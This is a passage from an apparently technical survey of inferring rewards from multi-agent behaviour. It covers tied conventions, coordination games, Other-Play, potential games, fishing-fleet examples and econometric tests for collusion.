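A proper likelihood has to divide the probability among the tied policies. If a reward $r$ has $K(r)$ optimal joint policies, and the agents are equally likely to settle on any of them, then

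$$P(\pi \mid r) = \begin{cases} 1/K(r) & \text{if } \pi \text{ is optimal for } r, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

If the cars keep left, the true reward has a likelihood of 1/2 and the zero reward has a likelihood of 1/4. A reward that makes keeping left the only optimum has a likelihood of 1. The correction therefore penalizes the zero reward, as it should, but also somewhat penalizes the true reward.

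The true reward loses little likelihood only if the analyst counts the team's choice of convention once. An analyst who treats each of 100 meetings as a new choice between the two tied policies gets a likelihood of $2^{-100}$ for the true reward, and will reject it. Ties in different places also multiply the number of optimal joint policies, so ten junctions that each have their own two-way tie give 1,024.

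Lin and colleagues' own program tends to produce ties. If it has to move the rewards away from the prior guess, it moves them only until the observed policy is as good as the best alternative. This happened with the two robots at the doorway, where the inferred total was 2 whichever robot went first. So whenever the observation changes the estimate, the observed policy is only tied for best under the inferred rewards, although the likelihood is based on the assumption that it is the unique optimum. A planner using those rewards could equally send robot A through first, which the observer never saw.

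### Three ways to read two cars that keep left

The following calculation is an illustration and does not come from a published experiment. Write $r_{LL}$ for the team's reward when both cars keep left, $r_{RR}$ when both keep right, and $r_{LR}$ and $r_{RL}$ for the two kinds of crash. If the cars always keep left, a single planner's behaviour is optimal when

$$r_{LL} \ge r_{RR}, \qquad r_{LL} \ge r_{LR}, \qquad r_{LL} \ge r_{RL}.$$

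The true reward satisfies these conditions, but so do the zero reward and many others.

If every reward has to lie between −1 and 1, the maximum-margin method assigns 1 to keeping left together and −1 to everything else, so it rates keeping right together as badly as a crash. Changing the limits would not help. The two policies tie under the true reward, so the margin between them is zero, as it is under the zero reward. Requiring a positive margin to exclude the zero reward therefore excludes the true reward too.

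A maximum entropy model can use the cars' occasional lapses. Suppose that in 100 meetings both cars keep left 95 times and both keep right 3 times, and that each kind of crash happens once. The analyst fits a joint model in which the probability of each outcome is proportional to $e^{r}$, with a separate reward for each outcome. The fitted probabilities then equal the observed shares, which gives

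$$r_{LL} - r_{RR} = \ln\tfrac{95}{3} \approx 3.46, \qquad r_{RR} - r_{LR} = \ln 3 \approx 1.10 .$$

Only differences matter in this model, so we can set the reward for a crash to zero:

| Outcome | True reward | Maximum margin | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep left | 1 | 1 | 4.55 |
| Both keep right | 1 | −1 | 1.10 |
| Crash | 0 | −1 | 0 |

Maximum entropy correctly ranks keeping right above a crash, but from very little evidence. The ranking depends on comparing three meetings in which both cars kept right with one crash, and the standard error of the difference is about 1.15, which is larger than the difference. If both cars had kept right only once, the method would have ranked keeping right no higher than a crash.

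More data from the same road would strengthen the evidence for the wrong reward. A noisy planner picks tied plans equally often, so under the true reward the model predicts as many meetings on the right as on the left. Its best fit to the data gives each of these outcomes a probability of 49% and each kind of crash 1%. The observed counts are more than $10^{23}$ times as probable under the inferred reward as under the true one, and another 100 meetings like these would square that factor.

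### When the convention is reversed

Now suppose an engineer gives a car the inferred reward and sends it to a country where everyone keeps right. With the maximum-margin reward, keeping right and crashing both pay −1, so the car has no reason to avoid a crash. With the maximum entropy reward, a car that always takes the best action keeps right. But if it is as noisy as the fitted model, it keeps left with probability

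$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{1.10}} \approx \frac14 ,$$

and crashes in a quarter of its meetings. Among drivers who keep left, the same car would crash about once in 96 meetings, so tests at home would not reveal the problem.

A planner controlling every car in the new country would also make a mistake if it used the maximum entropy reward. Under that reward, moving everyone to the left gains 3.46 per meeting, about three times the gain from keeping right instead of crashing. The planner would pay for new signs and accept crashes during the changeover, even though the true gain from switching is zero.

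### Teams that settle for less

With tied policies, the planner's inequalities at least allow the truth. They exclude it when a team stops at a joint policy that is only person-by-person optimal, such as two hunters who pool their catch and both keep hunting hare. Claus and Boutilier's climbing game shows how learners can get there. Agents A and B have three actions each and share this reward:

| | $a_0$ | $a_1$ | $a_2$ |
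|---|---|---|---|
| $b_0$ | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| $b_1$ | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| $b_2$ | 0 | 0 | 5 |

At first both agents choose nearly at random. Against a random partner, A's average reward is about −6.3 with $a_0$, −7.7 with $a_1$ and 3.7 with $a_2$, so it comes to prefer $a_2$. B likewise comes to prefer $b_2$, and the team's reward is 5. B then finds that $b_1$ gives 6 as long as A stays with $a_2$. Once B switches, A finds that $a_1$ gives 7, and both agents keep these actions. The joint action with reward 11 is still available, but if either agent switched to its part of that action alone, the reward would fall from 7 to −30.

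When the agents choose a joint action worth 7, an analyst who assumes a single planner concludes that no other joint action is better, not even the one worth 11. The true reward violates that condition, so the analyst can't recover it from more recordings. Although the agents share a reward, a maximum-margin rule would assign their best joint action the same reward as the two worth −30.

The agents may even know that they could do better. Claus and Boutilier compare learners that track only the value of their own actions with learners that track the value of every joint action. Joint-action learners can discover that the joint action they settled on is suboptimal and still be unlikely to leave it, because both agents would have to switch at once and the usual exploration methods rarely make that happen. Showing that a team understands its reward therefore doesn't show that its joint policy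 maximises that reward.

The danger is greater when the penalty for failing to coordinate is larger. In another of their games, two joint actions each give a reward of 10 and a third gives 2, but the agents are penalized if they aim for different 10s. With a penalty of 100, early exploration makes the actions that lead to the 10s look terrible, and the learners almost certainly settle on the joint action that gives 2. The smaller the penalty, the more often they reach one of the 10s.

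How the agents learned also matters. In preliminary experiments with a penalty of 10, Claus and Boutilier had the learners favour actions with a high best-case reward, weighted by how likely the partner was to match them. These learners reached one of the outcomes worth 10 every time. Someone studying artificial agents can often find out how they learned, and should do so before assuming that the agents found one of the best joint policies.

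A safer set of conditions compares the observed joint action only with those that one agent could reach by changing only its own action. In the climbing game, this leaves four inequalities instead of eight, and the true reward satisfies all of them. For four traffic signals with four settings each, it leaves 12 inequalities per state instead of 255. However, these conditions do not constrain the reward for the joint action worth 11 in the climbing game.

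### Partners trained apart

Equally good conventions can easily clash when agents train separately and then have to work together. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) report in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* that standard training methods typically produce arbitrary conventions that work among agents trained together but fail with unfamiliar partners.

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates this with a game in which two agents each choose one of ten levers and get a reward only if they choose the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. In self-play, where a program controls both agents during training, the pair learns to choose one of the nine levers with a reward of 1. Agents from separate training runs settle on different levers, so they get no reward when paired with each other.

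Other-Play is a training method that prevents this by using symmetries. Hu and colleagues define a symmetry as a relabelling $\phi$ of the states, actions and observations that leaves the transitions, observation probabilities and rewards unchanged. Self-play maximises the expected return $J(\pi^1, \pi^2)$. Other-Play instead maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi}\big[\,J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2))\,\big],$$

where $\phi$ is a symmetry drawn at random for the partner. Since the nine better levers are interchangeable, an agent that pulls one of them will match a relabelled partner only one time in nine. The 0.9 lever has no equivalent, so Other-Play agents always pull it and earn 0.9, even with partners from other training runs.

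An analyst who assumes a single planner would misread both kinds of agents. If a self-play pair always pulls the third lever, the maximum-margin method would assign that lever a higher reward than any other. If an Other-Play pair always pulls the 0.9 lever, the planner's inequalities imply that its reward is at least as high as the others', which is false. Pulling that lever is sensible for partners who couldn't agree on one beforehand, but a single planner would never choose it.

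Other-Play can't help the two cars coordinate. Swapping left and right is a symmetry, so every policy earns 1/2 on average with a partner whose labels are randomly swapped. With no third option like the 0.9 lever, the cars need a convention or some way to communicate.

The same thing happens in more complex tasks, such as the cooperative card game Hanabi, where players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives an example of a convention that self-play can produce, in which hinting "blue" tells the partner to play the first card from the left. An observer who inferred a reward from a pair using this convention might conclude that the team values hints about blue cards, when the hint is useful only because the partner knows the convention.

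Symmetries can't account for every clash between conventions, since even Other-Play agents can be incompatible in Hanabi. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports that they averaged 23.98 points in three-player games with copies of themselves, but only 17.36 when the players came from three training runs with the same reward and training method. Their policies may not be exactly tied, but each scores nearly as high as the game allows when playing with copies of itself.

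Wolski and colleagues tested whether separately trained agents coordinate even worse when they also run on different code. They trained 22 versions of Other-Play eight times each on the game Yokai and kept the 11 versions that played well. Pairs from separate runs of the same version scored 4.89 on average, and pairs from different versions scored 4.85. In this game, using different code therefore added little miscoordination beyond that from retraining. However, the study covered only one game and one training method, and Other-Play already aims to avoid arbitrary conventions.

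### Keeping the tied policies in the inference

The simplest remedy is to keep the inequalities and report the full range of rewards that satisfy them. If keeping left is worth 1 and all rewards lie between −1 and 1, keeping right could be worth anything in that range. Users can then see that the recordings contain almost no information about the reward for keeping right. If they need a single reward, the analyst can require a margin only over joint actions known to be worse, such as crashes, and allow the others to tie.

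A noisy model can include the convention as a hidden variable. Let $c$ be the tied policy that a group follows, chosen once for the whole record:

$$P(\text{record} \mid r) = \sum_c P(c \mid r) \prod_t P(\mathbf a_t \mid s_t, c, r).$$

Given $c$, the agents mostly follow that policy and sometimes make mistakes. Under the true reward, each convention has probability 1/2. A long record of keeping left then multiplies the likelihood of the true reward by 1/2 only once, instead of once for every meeting.

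An analyst can also require the reward to respect a symmetry $\phi$, so that $r(\phi(s), \phi(\mathbf a)) = r(s, \mathbf a)$. For the two cars, this means $r_{LL} = r_{RR}$ and $r_{LR} = r_{RL}$. If maximum margin is applied only to joint actions that the symmetry doesn't make equivalent, it gives 1 to both conventions and −1 to both kinds of crash. Maximum entropy pools the 98 successful meetings and the 2 crashes, and gives both conventions a reward $\ln 49 \approx 3.89$ higher than a crash. The noisy car sent to the other country would then crash once in 50 meetings instead of once in four.

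The analyst can check that swapping left and right leaves the physics unchanged, but can only assume that it also leaves the reward unchanged, as the constraint requires. Drivers who sit on the right of the car may prefer to keep left because they see oncoming traffic better, and inference under the constraint could never detect that preference. In the lever example, an analyst who saw ten identical handles and imposed full symmetry would force the inferred reward for the 0.9 lever to equal that of the others. In the climbing game, no symmetry connects the joint actions worth 7 and 11, so the constraint would not help.

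Data from several groups can provide evidence that two conventions are equally good, which would otherwise have to be assumed. Cars that keep left imply $r_{LL} \ge r_{RR}$, and cars elsewhere that keep right imply $r_{RR} \ge r_{LL}$. If both groups have the same reward and act optimally for it, the two conventions must be tied. If $G$ groups choose independently and are equally likely to choose either side, the chance that they all choose the same one is $2^{1-G}$, or 1 in 16 for five groups. Countries that copy their neighbours' rules provide less evidence because their choices aren't independent.

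The analyst should keep the groups' records separate. Suppose a second group keeps right 95 times out of 100, with the lapses reversed, and the analyst has twice as many recordings of the first group. The pooled records then contain 193 meetings on the left and 101 on the right. From these, the original maximum entropy model infers a reward for keeping left that is $\ln(193/101) \approx 0.65$ higher than for keeping right, only because the analyst recorded more of the drivers who keep left.

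Data from several groups can also mislead an analyst if one group is stuck at a worse joint action. If one pair in the climbing game settles at 7 and another at 11, the planner's inequalities from the two pairs force the inferred rewards for the two joint actions to be equal. The conditions that change only one agent's action avoid this error, but they don't compare the two joint actions. To compare them, the analyst could let the first pair talk before they play again. If they move together from 7 to 11 and stay there, that is evidence that 11 is better for the team. If the two joint actions were equally good, like two cars both keeping left or both keeping right, the pair would have no reason to switch.

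## What the inferred reward becomes when the agents are self-interested

Agents that share a reward have no reason to leave the best joint action once they reach it. Self-interested agents may be unable to stay at an outcome they all prefer, because each can gain by changing its own action while the others keep theirs. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. They get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0. Defecting gives a player more whatever the other does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), so two self-interested players both defect.

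If the recordings show both agents defecting, an analyst who assumes a single planner has to conclude that no other outcome has a higher total payoff. In fact the total is 2 for mutual defection, 6 for mutual cooperation, and 5 when only one agent defects. The true payoffs violate every condition that the single-planner assumption imposes, so more recordings would not help.

Knowing the payoffs beforehand doesn't help much. Suppose the analyst's prior guess is exactly right. With equal variances and no correlations, Lin and colleagues' cooperative program moves the payoffs just far enough from that guess to make mutual defection optimal for the pair:

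| Outcome | True payoffs | True total | Inferred payoffs | Inferred total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 and 3 | 6 | 2.25 and 2.25 | 4.5 |
| One defects | 5 and 0 | 5 | 4.75 and −0.25 | 4.5 |
| Both defect | 1 and 1 | 2 | 2.25 and 2.25 | 4.5 |

The analyst starts with a correct description of the dilemma but infers rewards under which the two agents have nothing to gain from cooperating.

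### Two boats in one bay

With a continuous choice, we can see how large the error is and what it depends on. The overfishing example below is invented, but overfishing is a common application. *Inverse Learning of the Altruism and Cost Level* (Cao, Dayanıklı and Shi, 2026) mentions it as a use for models of partly selfish populations.

Two boats fish the same bay. Boat $i$ fishes for $e_i$ hours a day, and each hour costs it 3 in fuel and labour. The catch from an hour's fishing is worth 12, minus 1 for every hour that either boat fishes that day. Boat $i$ therefore earns

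$$R_i = e_i\,(12 - e_1 - e_2) - 3e_i .$$

A self-interested boat adds hours until an extra hour would no longer raise its own earnings, which happens when $9 - 2e_i - e_j = 0$. Both boats then fish for 3 hours and earn 9 each, or 18 in total. Total earnings depend only on the combined hours $E = e_1 + e_2$ and equal $9E - E^2$. They are highest when the boats fish for 4.5 hours combined, which earns them 20.25 in total. The boats overfish because each ignores that an extra hour of its own fishing lowers the other's earnings by 3.

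Suppose an analyst knows everything about the bay except the hourly cost, and assumes that one planner runs both boats. A planner with hourly cost $\hat c$ would maximise $E(12 - E) - \hat c E$ and choose $E = (12 - \hat c)/2$. The observed total is 6 hours, so the analyst infers $\hat c = 0$, which fits the data perfectly but implies that fuel and labour are free.

Comparing the two conditions for an optimum shows where the missing cost went:

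$$\text{self-interested: } \frac{\partial R_i}{\partial e_i} = 0, \qquad\qquad \text{planner: } \frac{\partial R_i}{\partial e_i} + \sum_{j \ne i} \frac{\partial R_j}{\partial e_i} = 0 .$$

The planner's condition has an additional term for the effect on the other boats. Self-interested boats ignore this effect, so when the analyst fits the planner's condition to their behaviour, some other quantity has to cancel it. Here only the cost is free to change, which gives

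$$\hat c_i = c_i - \sum_{j\ne i} e_j .$$

In words, the inferred cost is the true cost minus the harm that an extra hour does to the other boats. If there are $n$ identical boats and the first hour's catch is worth about $A$, this becomes

$$\hat c = c - \frac{n-1}{n+1}\,(A - c) .$$

A boat alone in the bay harms no other boat, and the formula returns its true cost. With two boats, the estimate is too low by $(A - c)/3$, which equals 3 in this bay. Five boats would fish for 1.5 hours each, and the inferred cost would be −3, as if the crews would pay 3 an hour to fish. The true total earnings would fall to 11.25, but under the planner model this outcome would still count as the best the fleet could do.

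The inference can also hide differences between the boats. If one boat's hourly cost is 2 and the other's is 4, the first fishes for 4 hours and the second for 2. A planner would leave all the fishing to the cheaper boat, so an analyst who assumes a planner and sees both boats fishing must conclude that their costs are the same. The formula gives a cost of 0 for each.

### What happens when the fish decline

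The wrong cost doesn't matter as long as the analyst only describes the same two boats in the same bay. Suppose there are now fewer fish, and the 12 in the formula falls to 8:

| | Value 12 | Value 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Hours fished by self-interested boats | 6 | 3.33 |
| Hours predicted by the planner model | 6 | 4 |
| Total earnings of self-interested boats | 18 | 5.56 |
| Total earnings under a controller with the inferred reward | 18 | 4 |
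| Highest possible total earnings | 20.25 | 6.25 |

The planner model predicts too much fishing because it leaves out a cost that matters more when the catch is poor. A controller that maximises the inferred reward would send the boats out for those 4 hours, and they would earn 4, less than they would have earned without coordination.

The behaviour in the original bay also has another explanation. If each boat gives the other's earnings a weight $w$ relative to its own, both boats will still choose 3 hours as long as the hourly cost is $3(1-w)$. Selfish boats with a cost of 3 therefore behave the same as fully cooperative boats with no costs. Cao and colleagues warn that different combinations of preferences and costs can generally produce similar behaviour, although observing a second setting can help to separate them.

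### When selfish behaviour maximises a single function

The analyst in the example allowed only the cost to vary. A planner model with a more flexible team reward can do much better, because the two selfish boats behave exactly as if they were jointly maximising

$$\Phi(e_1, e_2) = 9(e_1 + e_2) - e_1^2 - e_2^2 - e_1 e_2 .$$

This function has its peak at 3 hours each. Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley studied functions of this kind in *Potential Games* (1996). A function $\Phi$ of the joint action is an exact potential if, whenever one agent changes its action and the others don't, $\Phi$ changes by the same amount as that agent's reward:

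$$\Phi(a^i, \mathbf a^{-i}) - \Phi(b^i, \mathbf a^{-i}) = R^i(a^i, \mathbf a^{-i}) - R^i(b^i, \mathbf a^{-i}) \quad \text{for every } i,\ a^i,\ b^i \text{ and } \mathbf a^{-i}.$$

At a joint action that maximises $\Phi$, no agent can raise $\Phi$ by changing only its own action, so no agent can raise its own reward that way either. The joint action is therefore a Nash equilibrium. A game with an exact potential is called a potential game.

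Suppose the analyst now uses the team reward

$$(A - c)(e_1 + e_2) - e_1^2 - e_2^2 - k\,e_1 e_2$$

and estimates both $c$ and $k$. In the original bay, every pair with $c + 3k = 6$ fits. One such pair is $c = 0$ and $k = 2$, the earlier answer. Another is $c = 3$ and $k = 1$, which is the potential. With the potential, the model correctly predicts 3.33 hours after the fish decline. If the analyst includes the same interaction term for every pair of boats, it also correctly predicts 7.5 hours for a fleet of five in the original bay. A planner model can therefore predict self-interested agents perfectly, provided that the data lead the analyst to the right $k$.

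But the potential is a poor measure of how well the boats are doing. When they go from the team optimum of 2.25 hours each to the selfish 3 hours each, the potential rises from about 25.3 to 27, while their earnings fall from 20.25 to 18.

The prisoner's dilemma has a potential too, and it ranks the outcomes in exactly the opposite order from the total payoff:

| Outcome | Total payoff | Potential |
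|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 6 | 0 |
| One defects | 5 | 2 |
| Both defect | 2 | 3 |

A maximum entropy planner model can recover this potential from noisy players. Suppose the players meet repeatedly, and before each round one of them, picked at random, chooses an action again. The probability of each action is proportional to $e^{R}$, where $R$ is the payoff it would give against the other player's current action. By a standard result, the long-run share of each outcome is then proportional to $e^{\Phi}$. Both players defect in 56% of the rounds and both cooperate in 3%. The joint model fits these shares exactly and returns the potential as the team reward, so better data make the analyst more confident in ranking mutual cooperation last.

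Even when self-interested agents reach the best outcome for the group, the potential can be misleading. In the stag hunt, the potential is equally high when both hunters hunt stag and when both hunt hare, although they get twice as much from stag.

### Why good predictions don't reveal welfare

For the two boats, the potential and the total earnings differ by only one term. Crowding reduces each boat's earnings by $e_1 e_2$. The total earnings include this loss twice, once for each boat, while the potential includes it once.

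Some effects on other agents don't appear in the potential. *Flows and Decompositions of Games* (2010) splits the payoffs of any game into potential, harmonic and nonstrategic parts. According to *Decomposition of games* (2019), a player's payoff in the nonstrategic part depends only on what the other players do. Adding or removing a nonstrategic part doesn't change the equilibria, because it gives no player a reason to act differently, but it can completely change which outcomes are efficient.

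For example, suppose we add 10 to a player's payoff in the prisoner's dilemma whenever the other player defects. Each player still gains 2 by defecting against a cooperator and 1 by defecting against a defector, so both defect as before. But mutual defection gives them 11 each and mutual cooperation only 3. The players behave identically in both games, although defecting leaves them badly off in the original game and as well off as they can be in the modified one.

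The same kind of change can make the planner's conclusion about the boats true. Suppose each hour a boat fishes also scares seals away from the other boat's nets, which is worth 3 to the other boat. Neither boat has a reason to change its hours, but the total earnings are now $12E - E^2$, which is highest at 6 hours. This is the team reward that the analyst inferred by setting the cost to zero. Without independent knowledge of how the boats affect each other, the analyst can't tell from the hours in this bay whether they are overfishing or doing as well as possible.

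Replacing the planner with a Nash equilibrium therefore isn't enough to recover welfare. With the equilibrium conditions, the analyst of the bay would correctly infer a cost of 3, but could calculate the best total only by already knowing how one boat's fishing reduces the other's catch. The equilibrium conditions are still an improvement because they allow the behaviour to be either efficient or inefficient, whereas the planner's conditions always imply that it is efficient.

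An analyst who assumes the players are self-interested can still infer that they couldn't do better together, because of the rule for choosing among rewards. Lin and colleagues also have a program for players in a Nash equilibrium. Among the rewards that make the observed policy an equilibrium, it favours those under which the total value is high and close to what the players could achieve by cooperating. Applied to mutual defection, with a limit on the size of the rewards, it returns rewards under which mutual defection is at least as good for the pair as any other outcome.

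### Games without a potential

An exact potential requires a kind of symmetry in how the agents affect one another. The two boats have it because an extra hour by either one lowers the value of the other's hours by the same amount. Suppose instead that boat A fishes at the mouth of a river and boat B fishes further up, so that A's fishing reduces B's catch but B's doesn't affect A:

$$R_A = e_A\,(9 - e_A), \qquad R_B = e_B\,(9 - e_A - e_B).$$

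Selfish boats now fish for 4.5 hours (A) and 2.25 hours (B). If A's hourly cost rises by 1, A cuts back to 4 hours, more fish get through to B, and B fishes for 0.25 hours longer. If B's hourly cost rises by 1 instead, B cuts back and A's hours stay the same.

No planner would respond in this way. If a planner maximises any smooth function of the two efforts, minus the boats' costs, then for small changes the effect of A's cost on B's hours must equal the effect of B's cost on A's hours. If the planner weights the two boats' costs differently, one effect can be larger than the other, but either both are zero or neither is. An analyst can always find a team reward that fits one observed pair of efforts, but however flexible that reward is, it will make wrong predictions for at least one of the boats when costs change.

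However, a single function's predictions get worse gradually as a game moves away from a potential game. *Flows and Decompositions of Games* shows that the approximate equilibria of any game can be found from the equilibria of the closest potential game. If the two boats on the river affected each other almost equally, a single function would predict their behavior almost correctly.

Agents with directly opposed interests are a more extreme case. One agent's gain is the other's loss, so the sum of their rewards is the same whatever they do. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2025) shows that this happens, for instance, when every agent values harm to the others as much as its own welfare. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, the planner's conditions don't exclude the true rewards here. But a constant sum satisfies those conditions for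 every joint policy, so the behaviour provides no information about what either agent wants.

In the weakest prior that Lin and colleagues use for their soccer game, a player's expected reward is 0.5 with the ball and −0.5 without it, so the two players' expected rewards always add up to zero. An analyst who ran the cooperative program with this prior would get the same prior back, whether the players attacked, defended or stood still.

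A noisy planner model can return a reward that looks more informative but is still wrong. Suppose the kicker and the goalkeeper in a penalty kick each pick a side. The goalkeeper saves every shot when both pick left, half the shots when both pick right, and none when they pick different sides. In equilibrium, each player independently picks left a third of the time. A joint maximum entropy model fitted to many kicks gives each player an extra reward of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ for picking right, whatever the other does, even though each player's chance of success depends on which side the other picks.

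### Using a team reward only to predict

An analyst might still defend a team reward as a compact way to predict behaviour. The analyst needs only one reward function instead of one for each agent, and can maximize it instead of searching for an equilibrium.

*Learning Game-Theoretic Models of Multiagent Trajectories Using Implicit Layers* (2020) uses potentials in this way to predict how several agents will move. In its model, each agent's reward is the sum of three terms. The first depends on everybody's path and is the same for all agents, such as a shared dislike of near misses. The second depends only on the agent's own path, and the third only on the other agents' paths. The common term plus every agent's own term is always a potential for such a game. The method looks for equilibria within regions where the potential has a single peak, so it can make separate predictions when, for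 example, drivers could pass on either side.

This defence works if the game has a potential, or nearly has one, and the analyst's family of team rewards includes it. The agents must also settle at the maximum of the potential, not just at a joint action where no agent can increase the potential by changing its own action alone.

The agents must also remain self-interested in the situation that the analyst wants to predict. If a single company buys both boats, it will maximise their total earnings and fish for 4.5 hours, but the potential, which was inferred as a "team reward", will still predict 6.

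Even when all these conditions hold, the analyst can't use the potential to decide what should happen. Suppose a harbour authority considers a tax of 2.25 per hour. The potential correctly predicts that the boats will reduce their fishing to 4.5 hours. The total, including the tax revenue, rises from 18 to 20.25. An official who treated the potential as the fleet's welfare would wrongly reject the tax, because it moves the boats away from the potential's maximum.

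### Experiments with self-interested agents

Very few experiments fit a team reward to agents known to be self-interested. Lin and colleagues generated both cooperative and Nash equilibrium play on the same grid games but did not fit the cooperative model to the equilibrium play. Muench and colleagues did not run their joint-control model on the walkers with different rewards, because it cannot give each walker its own reward.

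Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) test the self-interested case directly in *Individual-Level Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games*. A mean field game models a very large population of identical agents, each responding to the distribution of the whole population instead of to particular individuals. An earlier method treated the population as a single decision-maker whose state is this distribution and whose reward is the agents' average reward. Chen and colleagues point out that this decision-maker acts like a central controller, so the method is valid only if the population maximises its average reward. *On Imitation in Mean-field Games* (2023) likewise concludes that the method implicitly assumes socially optimal behaviour and can infer biased rewards when agents don't cooperate.

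The test used five simulated models with 100 agents each. In three of them (investment in product quality, the spread of malware, and rock-paper-scissors), the demonstrators played a Nash equilibrium. In the other two (virus infection, and a choice between left and right), they maximised the average reward. The researchers applied the central-controller method and their own, which infers an individual agent's reward and assumes that the agent responds optimally to the population. They then calculated the best behaviour for the whole population under each inferred reward and compared it with the best behaviour under the true reward. This comparison tests whether a planner could use the inferred reward, which matters more here than whether that reward reproduces the demonstrations.

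With self-interested demonstrators, the individual method came close to the correct behaviour in all three models, while the central-controller method deviated more. With cooperative demonstrators, both methods came close. When the researchers changed the dynamics after the inference, the individual method had much smaller errors than the central-controller method in the three self-interested models and similar errors in the cooperative ones.

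We would expect this pattern if the planner assumption caused the errors, but the comparison has two weaknesses. A single simulated run gave the individual method 100 recordings and the central-controller method only one. The central-controller method still did well on the cooperative models, but those have only two and three states, whereas two of the three self-interested models have ten. Some of the difference may come from having too little data for a larger problem. Rock-paper-scissors, with three states, is the fairest comparison, and the central-controller method did worse there too.

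Chen and colleagues also write that if a mean field game has only one equilibrium, it is the social optimum. But the fishing example shows that an analyst can't assume a planner just because the equilibrium is unique. The bay has exactly one equilibrium for any number of identical boats, and it gets worse as the fleet grows. A hundred self-interested boats would earn about 0.79 in total, although 20.25 was possible.

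Villin and Dimitrakakis provide related evidence of the harm a misread reward can do, although they didn't fit a team reward. They simulated a kitchen with three chefs, two of whom worked at a time. Each chef had its own reward for cooking or delivering food and was either indifferent or slightly hostile to its partner. The researchers inferred the chefs' rewards, then replaced one chef with an artificial partner that gave an adjustable weight to the other chef's inferred reward.

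One existing method, given data from only one pair of chefs, failed to separate what a chef wanted from how it felt about its partner. When the researchers used these estimates to make the artificial partner more altruistic, the real chef did no better and sometimes did worse, because the partner was acting on a wrong estimate of what the chef wanted. On a scale where random guessing scores 1, the error in the chef's resulting value was 0.450. The researchers' own method had an error of 0.025 with data from all three pairs and 0.330 with data from only one.

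## Testing from data whether the agents act as one planner

An analyst can test the single-planner assumption by observing how the agents respond when their setting changes. Behaviour in one setting is not enough, because for any fixed joint policy there is some team reward that fits it.

### A second season in the bay

Take the two boats again, where an hour's catch is worth 12, minus 1 for every hour that either boat fishes. Let each give the other's earnings a weight $w$ relative to its own, so that $w = 0$ for self-interested boats and $w = 1$ for boats that a planner controls. If an hour costs $c$ and $A$ stands for the 12, each boat fishes for

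$$e = \frac{A - c}{3 + w}$$

hours. Seeing both boats fish for 3 hours therefore shows only that $c = 3 - 3w$.

Now suppose the fish decline and $A$ falls to 8. Self-interested boats with a cost of 3 cut back to 1.67 hours each, while fully cooperative boats with no costs cut back only to 2. The two seasons give two equations for the two unknowns. If the hours fall by $\Delta e$, then

$$w = \frac{4}{\Delta e} - 3 .$$

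A fall of 1.33 hours gives $w = 0$ and a fall of 1 hour gives $w = 1$.

The change in $A$ has to be large compared with the errors in the records. If $A$ fell only to 11, self-interested boats would fish for 2.67 hours and cooperative ones for 2.75, a difference of five minutes. Even with the fall to 8, an error of 0.1 hours in $\Delta e$ can move the estimate for self-interested boats from 0 to about −0.2 or 0.25.

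The calculation also assumes that the weight and the hourly cost are the same in both seasons, which can easily be false. Suppose the boats are self-interested but their crews get tired, so the cost of an extra hour rises from 0 at the start to 3 after three hours of fishing. These boats fish for 3 hours in the first season and 2 in the second, just as cooperative boats with no costs would.

### How economists detect a cartel

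Economists have the same problem when they want to know whether firms collude. A cartel that maximises its members' total profit is a single planner, and outsiders rarely know the firms' costs. Bresnahan (1982), in *The Oligopoly Solution Concept Is Identified*, showed how to infer the firms' conduct from prices and quantities alone. His model describes the sellers by

$$P + \theta\, Q\, P'(Q) = MC(Q),$$

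where $Q$ is the total quantity, $P(Q)$ the price at which buyers take it and $MC$ the cost of one more unit. The conduct parameter $\theta$ measures how far the sellers take into account that selling more lowers the price. It is 0 under perfect competition, $1/n$ for $n$ identical self-interested firms that each choose a quantity, and 1 for a perfect cartel. For the two boats, $\theta = (1 + w)/2$.

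If demand is a straight line with slope $-b$ and the cost of one more unit is $m_0 + m_1 Q$, the equation becomes

$$P = m_0 + (m_1 + \theta b)\, Q .$$

When demand rises or falls without changing its slope, price and quantity move along this line, so the observer can measure the line's slope. But that slope is $m_1 + \theta b$, so a competitive industry with steeply rising costs looks the same as a cartel whose costs rise more slowly. The boats with tired crews are an example.

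Bresnahan's solution is to find something that changes the slope of demand, such as the price of a substitute. Suppose that in a third season the fish spread out, so that an hour's catch is worth 9, minus 0.5 for every hour that either boat fishes. If both boats still fished for 3 hours, an hour's catch would be worth 6, as in the first season, but an extra hour of fishing would lower that value by less.

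| Season | Self-interested, cost of 3 per hour | Self-interested, tired crews | One planner, no costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value 12, falling by 1 | 3 hours each | 3 hours each | 3 hours each |
| Value 8, falling by 1 | 1.67 | 2 | 2 |
| Value 9, falling by 0.5 | 4 | 3.6 | 4.5 |

A planner responds most because, unlike a self-interested boat, it counts the damage an extra hour does to both boats' catches, and that damage has halved. With data from all three seasons, the analyst can distinguish the planner from the boats with tired crews.

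Matsumura and Otani (2026), in *Revisiting the Identification of the Conduct Parameter in Homogeneous Goods Markets*, prove that changes in slope are necessary and sufficient for identifying $\theta$. Their result corrects a condition that Lawrence Lau published in 1982. In reward inference, the equivalent is a change in how strongly the agents affect one another. Making the whole task more or less rewarding may not be enough.

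Agents can also switch between cooperating and competing over time. *Competition and Collusion in the American Automobile Industry* (1987) examines 1955, when quantities and prices in the American car market suggested a price war. Using the same assumptions about costs and demand, it compares a collusive model with a competitive Nash equilibrium. The collusive model fits 1954 and 1956, and the competitive one fits 1955. An analyst who pooled the three years and fitted a single planner would have had the wrong model for 1955. Likewise, if the two boats stopped cooperating when the fish declined, comparing the seasons would give a misleading weight.

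### Afriat's test for a group

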